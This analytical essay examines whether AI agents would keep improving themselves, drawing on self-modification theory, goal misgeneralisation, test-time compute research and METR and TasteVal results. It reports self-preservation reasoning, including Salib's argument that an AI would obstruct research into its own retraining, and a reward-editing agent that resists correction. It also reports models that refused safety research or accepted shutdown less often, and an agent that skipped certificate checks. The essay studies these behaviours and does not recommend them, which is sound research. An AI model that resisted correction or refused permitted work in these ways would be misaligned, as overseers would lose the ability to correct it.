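Bostrom's claim is more convincing for another of his examples, an agent that cares only about its home planet. Such an agent has no use for distant stars except to help it run and defend the planet, so it loses nothing by turning them all into computers and defences.

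If it sends a question to a computer in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, it will wait 5 million years for the answer. That delay may be acceptable for a plan covering the next billion years, but not for most decisions about a planet. Bringing the matter home would take even longer and use energy that could have powered the computers.

Bostrom doesn't expect the process to last forever either. He notes that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant regions drift out of reach and eventually the agent can acquire nothing more. He also says that for agents without the technology to collect resources efficiently, gathering more may often not be worth the effort. An agent that had collected everything it could reach would still have a finite amount of matter to build its memory from, so it would again have a finite number of programs to choose from,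 though far too many to check.

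## The risk that an improved agent will serve different goals

An agent whose goal is to make paperclips may have a good reason not to install a better program, even if the program is ready and the agent has plenty of time and free computing power. The new program might pursue a different goal. This risk would remain even if thinking took no time or energy. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to deal with it by studying every change closely. Salib thinks most AIs capable of improving themselves would find they couldn't do it safely, and so wouldn't do it.

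### Why an AI might fear its successor

Salib argues that advanced AI could endanger other AIs for the same reasons it is commonly thought to endanger people. The standard argument combines the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence with the claim that alignment (giving an AI the goals its maker intends) is hard. This reasoning applies whether the maker is a human or an AI.

In the simplest case, a paperclip AI builds a separate, more capable AI to collect steel, and the steel collector starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible itself, the original has to compete with a more capable rival for the same metal.

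The paperclip AI could instead train its successor on a shared score that rises whenever either of them makes a paperclip, or retrain itself on that score so that there is no second agent. Salib argues that neither method is safe, because an AI may not care about the score that trained it. An AI that earned its score by bending metal into paperclips may come to value bending metal. Its successor may find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would consider the cast metal wasted.

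Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have seen it in simple systems. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a place where chests outnumbered keys. When the researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, although half were useless.

An AI that knew exactly what it valued could try to write those values into its successor. But the values of present systems are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and Salib expects the AI to find them as hard to read as we do. The AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to bend the metal itself, each copy will want to do the bending too and will be another rival.

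Unwanted changes already pass from one version of a system to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a program that revises both a working agent and its own method of revising. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with unofficial security certificates, so the program added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of practice on clean ones. This was a bad habit rather than a new final goal. The paper also says that evidence is still limited for systems that revise and then reuse their own improvement procedures.

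### The predicted plateau

In Salib's account, an AI will refrain from improving itself only while it is able to do so, recognises the danger from a more capable system, and can't yet align that system with its own goals. It could gain these three abilities in any order. If it can solve alignment first, it will improve itself as soon as it is able to. If self-improvement comes first and alignment last, it will improve itself for a while and then stop when it recognises the danger.

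Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment, because each ability seems to require the previous one and something more. Most people can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

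Recognising a danger doesn't always stop people, as the companies building AI show. Salib partly blames arms races, which he thinks AIs could avoid more easily. Only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves, and they might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. But a single AI that ignored or misjudged the danger could restart the race.

AI progress had not levelled off by late 2026. In October, Pu and colleagues described the newest models as better at coding, using tools and carrying out tasks with many steps. AI systems were already writing most of the code at the companies that build them, which put them well past the average person in the skills needed to improve AI. A prediction of a plateau would therefore have been wrong without Salib's proviso, but with it the prediction is mostly untested, because companies can train the next model without the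 present one's agreement.

There is a little evidence about what the models would choose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and sometimes said they shouldn't take part in their own training. This looks like what Salib predicted, but they said they refused because such work needed human approval and oversight. Refusals were about as common overall when the research concerned a different model, although the models could have seen that model as a replacement too.

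Some of the refusals fit Salib's account better. When the research was meant to reduce self-preservation, the two Claude models often defended it as legitimate in certain circumstances. But GPT-5 showed no similar pattern of refusals, and Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. So not all capable models share the wish to avoid change, if that is what it was.

### An AI that won't build a stronger one

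Gans (2017) reaches a narrower conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier paper that models an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. A paperclip AI begins with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is to gain power. That AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip AI could then make no paperclips, so it leaves the other AI switched off.

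The AI in Gans's model does switch on a specialist in research, because Gans assumes that a researcher can't seize anything. The AI therefore gives up additional power but keeps improving its knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with Tarsney's account, in which knowledge is a kind of power. A researcher that understood the world much better than its maker might soon become powerful.

Salib objects to two strong assumptions in the model, that an AI can improve only by creating specialists and that it can't align them. Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI told a specialist to gather power, hand it over and stop, the specialist could never be quite sure it had finished, so it would keep gathering, much as Bostrom's agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips. But he accepts that if a single AI could learn and stay committed to its original goal, it would have no reason to hold back, and he says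 he can't settle in his paper whether this is possible.

### Perfect and imperfect agents

In other formal work, the agent rewrites itself directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that makes two choices at every step: what to do in the world, and which program will make the next choice. They compare three ways in which it might judge its options:

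- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. If it plays chess for a reward and finds a way to edit its goal, it will give itself full marks for every position and stop caring about chess.
- An "ignorant" agent judges by its present goal but assumes that its present program will go on making the choices. It sees no difference between a good rewrite and a disastrous one, so it may damage itself by accident.
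- A "realistic" agent judges by its present goal and takes into account that the new program will make the choices. It won't edit its goal, because it can see that its later self would play worse chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible program, every program it switches to will also choose perfectly by its original goal, so the option to rewrite itself is harmless. But the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do, and Salib's AI fears self-improvement because it lacks that knowledge.

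Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak study an imperfect agent in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They keep the same basic model, in which each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for γ times as much as the one before. They compare four imperfections: the agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong goal, hold slightly inaccurate beliefs, or discount the future too heavily.

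Only imperfect choices get worse as the agent rewrites itself. If its choices at the start are allowed to fall short of the best by ε in total value, then by step *t* its expected loss from there on can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With γ = 0.99, the agent can achieve at most 100. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the start to 1 after about 460 steps and 100 after about 920. Valued from the start, a loss at step 460 is discounted to about a hundredth of its size, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 now can tolerate a loss of 1 then.

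An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal never picks a program that does worse by that goal, so its error doesn't grow as it rewrites itself. If it misjudges the value of each step by at most 0.01, it can lose no more than 2 of the 100, however many times it rewrites itself. Inaccurate beliefs can do much more harm, though that harm doesn't grow with more rewrites either. If the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to a thousandth at each step, it can lose no more than about 18.

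These are worst cases for an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. The agent loses at most 0.01 from the whole deterioration, judged from the start with its own discounting. An agent that truly cares so little about the distant future has almost no reason to avoid it. The result is more alarming for designers who care about the distant future and added the discount only to make the calculations manageable.

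### What a 1 per cent risk does

Neither of these models says how large an improvement has to be to justify the risk. Suppose a change has a probability *p* of replacing the agent's goal with one that is worthless to it, and otherwise raises what it can achieve by a fraction *g*. The change is worth making if

$$(1-p)(1+g) > 1$$

If a change carries a 1 per cent risk that the improved agent will serve different goals, it has to raise the agent's achievement by slightly more than 1 per cent to be worthwhile. This is true whether the agent has a thousand or a billion at stake, because the possible loss grows in proportion to the stakes, as the loss from delay does.

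After 100 such changes, the probability that the agent still has its original goal is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The changes may still be rational. If each one raises achievement by 2 per cent, an agent that makes all 100 can expect to achieve about 2.7 times as much of its original goal, even though it will probably end up pursuing a different one.

With diminishing returns, the agent should soon stop improving itself. If the first change raises its achievement by 32 per cent, the next by 16 per cent and so on, it should make five changes and refuse the sixth, which would add only 1 per cent. An agent that already expects to achieve more than 99 per cent of what is possible should refuse even a change that would make it perfect.

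This risk greatly weakens the strongest case for continual self-improvement. The AI that wanted to turn the supercluster into paperclips had reason to improve itself for a billion years. If each year of improvement also carries a 1 per cent risk of changing its goal, it should stop after about a hundred years.

High stakes therefore don't make the risk worth taking, but they can justify more effort to reduce it. Suppose a change carries a 1 per cent risk, and each check uses up one unit of value and removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk. With a thousand units at stake, the agent should check once. With a billion at stake, it should check seven times, which reduces the risk to one in a billion. But if the agent can't tell what goals its successor has, repeating the same check won't help.

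### Ways around the risk

Salib accepts that an AI may solve alignment for itself. A forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes much the same argument as his and allows the same exception. A reply in the discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* suggests that an AI would find the problem easier than we do, since it could study its own workings and experiment on copies of itself. Such a solution wouldn't necessarily help people, because the AI might use it to preserve goals we dislike.

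According to the same reply, a successor may keep some of the original agent's goals. If a failed change would still leave the agent with half of what it wanted, a 1 per cent risk of failure is worth taking for a gain of just over 0.5 per cent. An agent that expects to be destroyed if it doesn't change can rationally accept a far greater risk.

An agent could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems might begin by building a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. But ten steps that each carry a 0.1 per cent risk are together about as dangerous as one step with a 1 per cent risk, so small steps help only if they make each change much easier to check or undo.

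A change of goal is difficult to undo if the new version of the agent is in charge, because it will prefer its new goal. For example, the chess player that gave itself full marks would try to stop anyone from restoring the old scoring. The original agent therefore needs to keep control until it has tested its successor. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far a system's goals drift over repeated rounds of improvement, so that designers can catch the drift before it builds up.

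An agent can improve in many ways without a new program, such as by learning a fact, consulting an expert or buying a faster processor. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns is still following its original program, provided that program specified how to learn. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively safe, though he suspects that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Learning isn't entirely safe for present systems either. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents that remembered users' claims became more inclined to flatter those users in later conversations.

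Finally, people may improve an AI whether or not it wants them to. Salib notes that they are also likely to stop running the old version, which gives the AI a further reason to obstruct their research. But if it can't prevent the change, it may prefer to improve itself, since it would at least be trying to keep its own goals.

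## How people, animals and AI systems respond to costly thought

If high stakes justify more thought, people should spend longer on a question when the right answer pays more, and they should get it right more often. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a right answer. Others could earn 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

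People often get these questions wrong. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people immediately answer 10. Another gave the error rates of a scan and a 1 per cent chance that a woman aged 40 has breast cancer, and asked how likely she was to have cancer if the scan was positive. The answer is about 8 per cent, and most students guessed too high. A third asked which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule about the cards was true.

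The large bonus made students slower on every kind of question:

| Question | Right answers, small bonus | Extra time with large bonus | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and similar | 38% | 35% | +9.9 points |
| Scan, in percentages | 11% | 47% | −2.7 points |
| Scan, in numbers of women | 25% | 52% | +7.5 points |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 30% | −4.8 points |
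| Cards with drinks and ages | 59% | 28% | +2.8 points |

Only the change on the bat-and-ball problem is too large to put down to chance. In another task, an irrelevant number pulled students' estimates towards it just as strongly when the bonus was large. Across all the tasks, students took 39 per cent longer when the bonus was a hundred times as large. A panel of 68 economists and Harvard students had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25 per cent.

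In the card puzzle, 14 per cent of students across all the bonus levels chose the right cards when the cards showed numbers and colours, compared with 57 per cent when the same puzzle was about catching under-age drinkers in a bar. The familiar setting helped far more than a bonus worth a month's income. Enke and colleagues conclude that solving these problems depends less on effort than on finding the right way to look at them. The bat-and-ball problem may be an exception because anyone who doubts their first answer can easily check it.

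This is a problem for the argument that high stakes justify almost any amount of thinking to improve accuracy, because the argument assumes that more time makes the agent more accurate. A student who doesn't know how to combine the two probabilities in the scan question would gain little from another three minutes on it, but a lot from a lesson in statistics. So the experiment counts against thinking longer with the same method, but it doesn't weaken the case for finding a better method and may strengthen it.

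It is less clear whether the students thought for the right length of time. Those who spent an extra minute on a question were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The bonus depended on one of two questions, picked at random, so if the extra minute caused the improvement, it was worth about 65 shillings to a student with the large bonus. That is nearly an hour's pay for someone who earned the median 12,000 shillings in a 160-hour month (75 shillings an hour), yet nobody used all 100 minutes allowed. With the small bonus, the same minute was worth less than one shilling, so stopping was sensible.

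The students with the large bonus may have stopped much too early, found thinking unpleasant, been overconfident, or believed that more thinking wouldn't help. Enke and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. In each case, people don't reliably respond to higher stakes by thinking until they are nearly certain.

### Guppies with larger brains

An animal with a larger brain has to feed it, which leaves less energy for the rest of its body. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend their experiment on both sides of this trade-off. They had bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, starting with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents. They continued the large-brained lines with the offspring of parents that had the heaviest brains for their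 body length, and the small-brained lines with the offspring of those that had the lightest.

The large-brained females did better than the small-brained ones in a learning task. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer young. In a follow-up, *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, large-brained females grew more slowly in their first weeks, and the large-brained fish didn't make up for their smaller guts by eating more readily or digesting better.

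The benefits varied with the task and the sex of the fish. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test in which 96 females from the seventh generation had to keep adjusting as the rewarded choice changed. By the fifth generation, breeding had already produced differences of 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons between the two kinds of fish. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports a further difference between the sexes. The biologists Healy and Rowe have questioned whether the original learning task showed that larger-brained fish learn better at all.

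These results bear on the sixth step of the argument for endless improvement, which says that no other use of the same resources would serve the goal better. Guppies evidently could have evolved larger brains, since a few generations of breeding produced them. The most likely reason they hadn't is that a larger gut and more offspring were a better use of the energy where they lived. Natural selection set the size of their brains and the researchers then changed it, so the fish made no decision themselves.

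### What longer reasoning buys an AI system

Language models reason by writing intermediate steps before they answer, so their developers can measure the effect of extra thinking fairly precisely. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes several ways to use more computation on an answer. A model can make many separate attempts, refine one attempt step by step, or adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

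Separate attempts are the easiest to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls exponentially as *n* grows. If a model succeeds half the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

A test contains many problems, though, and some are harder than others. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts is then

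$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Ten attempts leave 9 per cent of the problems unsolved, and it takes 99 attempts to get down to 1 per cent. The error on the whole test now falls as a power of the number of attempts, although the error on each problem falls exponentially. If the test also includes problems that the model can never solve, the error stops falling when only those are left. So we shouldn't expect all measurements to follow a curve of the same shape, and researchers haven't found that they do.

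*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) says there is still no universal scaling law for test-time compute. It reports an experiment in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling added about the same amount. While this pattern holds, an agent with twice as much at stake should make twice as many attempts, but the pattern can't hold once accuracy nears 100 per cent. The survey also reports a proof that the failure rate follows a power law for one method of choosing between attempts.

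As a single chain of reasoning gets longer, accuracy tends to level off. *s1* (2025) tested a model on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, where it got 57 per cent right using about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. With every method compared, the gains eventually levelled off, the model ran out of room for more text, or it stopped following instructions about length. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes diminishing returns and saturation with large amounts of computation.

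The gains before that point can be large. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), small models that use their extra computing well can sometimes outperform much larger ones. But making many attempts helps only if something can pick out the right one, as a proof checker can in mathematics. When nobody can check the answers, the model has to choose between its own attempts, and if they all share a mistake, making more of them does not help correct it.

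### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models very easy questions with irrelevant material inserted. For example, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added some statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent.

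The researchers also asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this.

In a second version of the experiments, the models determined how long they reasoned. Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. Longer answers were also less accurate on a set of 200 logic puzzles, and the pattern was more consistent than when the researchers set the length. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a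 model that goes wrong early may write more as a result, so the error may cause the extra reasoning.

The results also differed between models. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distraction was code and the researchers set the reasoning length. None of the models got worse on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned longer. Gema and colleagues designed their questions to find failures, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't conclude that long reasoning usually reduces accuracy.

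They found that a further step of reasoning can leave an agent worse off, even if it uses no time or other resources. Good's theorem rules this out for an agent that is certain to respond well to what it learns, but Opus 4 did not meet that condition when it was counting fruit. For an agent like this, the second step of the argument for endless improvement needs to distinguish better reasoning, which would help the agent, from more reasoning, which might not.

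Longer reasoning also sometimes changed models' stated preferences. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being shut down, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning got longer. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent. Sonnet 4's answers often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real. An agent that tries to preserve its goals might therefore have to be careful about thinking as well as about installing a new program.

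### The returns to building a better model

Much larger gains have come from better models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the length of a task to the chance of success.

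In January, METR (2026) estimated that AI time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful in AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. They had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

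The trend seems solid, but the horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Doublings also don't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

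Models have also improved less on work that is hard to score. METR asked some of them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

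Even a perfect measure of time horizons wouldn't give us the returns to improvement, because it leaves out what the improvement cost. AI companies greatly increased their spending on computers and researchers over the same years. As with transistors, productivity can fall despite steady doubling if spending rises fast enough.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses more directly whether improvements lead to further improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.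 This is the best evidence so far for the eighth step, that another worthwhile improvement will always be available, though a year of acceleration is weak evidence that this will always be true. Outsiders also can't check the assessment properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Research with a fixed supply of computing

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured progress with the computing held fixed in *TasteVal*, which makes their results easier to interpret. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same separate coding model did the programming in every case. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

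The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Their final scores have improved much more slowly. Performance, measured only by the quality of the result after the full 40 hours, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, ten months of progress would make models ten times as efficient but their final results only 1.6 times as good, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. As with chess ratings, some of this may be due to the scale, since a score twice as far above a weak starting solution may be worth more than twice as much to whoever wants the result.

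None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems this could be chance. Progress has been fastest where a model can try something, get a clear score and try again.

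The same experiment directly compared thinking harder with being a better model. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, that had to keep reasoning between experiments. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at its highest setting, but the margin of error runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have gained anything. The extra reasoning raised the total cost by 53 per cent.

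The extra reasoning was a poor investment unless chips were so scarce that an hour on one was worth about twice its rent or more. The chip cost $2.50 an hour, or $100 for the full 40 hours. A gain of 1.38 times saves about 11 of those hours, worth $28. The extra reasoning raised the combined cost of the chip and the reasoning by 53 per cent, or at least $53. The newer Opus 5.5 did about as well as the hard-thinking Opus 5.0, which cost 42 per cent more to run. Opus 5.5 also cost money to develop, but that cost can be spread over every later use, as Omohundro's argument about lasting improvements would suggest.

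### What models choose when they have a choice

We have very little evidence about whether AI models weigh the cost of thinking against its benefits. Researchers have often measured how well models do with a given amount of reasoning, but they have rarely tested whether a model reasons for longer when it has more at stake. Few, if any, clear experiments have tested whether a model tries to improve itself without being asked.

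The experiments by Gema and colleagues described above bear indirectly on how AI systems respond to costly thought. Models wrote longer reasoning when a question contained more distractions, although it was no harder. They were also misled by questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question described a room of people with a 50.7 per cent chance that two shared a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. The models matched this to the birthday paradox and tried to apply the complicated solution. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because it no longer made that match. How much these models reasoned depended on how a question looked. Limited agents need rules like this that take little computation, but this one worked badly for these questions.

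TasteVal comes nearest to testing how well models judge which information is worth gathering, because they had limited computing and had to decide which experiments to run. Opus 5.5 chose well. But the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. It also seldom abandoned an idea while an experiment was running, except when the code was faulty, so it sometimes kept using computing to get information it didn't need.

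In TasteVal, by contrast, there was no penalty for thinking. The models could write as much as they liked within the overall limit of 120 hours, and only time on the chip counted against their budget. An agent that wanted the best possible score should have used every idle hour to plan. Yet the ordinary Opus 5.0 could stop and wait for its experiments to finish, and to get more reasoning out of it, the researchers had to build a version that couldn't. That version searched the literature more widely, wrote down predictions, and set conditions for giving up on an experiment, all of which the ordinary version could have done. This is evidence against the idea that models will think as much as they can whenever there is no penalty for it, but only weak evidence, because the extra reasoning may not have helped.

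### Whose improvement is it?

When Anthropic trains a new model, the company spends the money and computing and gets the benefit. The model that helps write the code doesn't pay for the computing, and it usually isn't the one that improves, since the company trains a successor. High returns therefore explain why developers keep improving their models, but they don't show that a model wants to be improved or that, if it had resources of its own, it would spend them on improvement.

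The same is true of how much a model thinks. Developers offer effort settings such as low, medium and high, customers choose one and pay for it, and training determines what the model does within that setting. A model that reasons for an hour about a theorem may do so because people rewarded long reasoning during training. Among the subjects in these experiments, only the students in Nairobi both gave up their own time to think and kept what they earned from it.

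The measurements of AI systems very strongly support (a), that better cognition is useful. They also show that the companies act on it, which is enough to make AI systems improve quickly whatever the systems would choose. But (b) is a claim about what an agent will do for its own goals, and a developer's spending can't confirm it. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the few models that refused to help with research on their own training gave human oversight as their reason, so their refusals don't refute (b) either.

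A better test would give a model a long job unrelated to AI, a budget it could use as it liked, and tools for improving itself, without suggesting that it do so. The theory predicts that the model would use part of the budget to improve its methods, and that it would use more when the job was longer and less when each improvement took more of the budget. Even if the model did this, we would have to find out whether its developers had trained it to improve its own tools. Many developers have good commercial reasons to do so, and a model trained that way might keep improving its tools after it had stopped being worthwhile.
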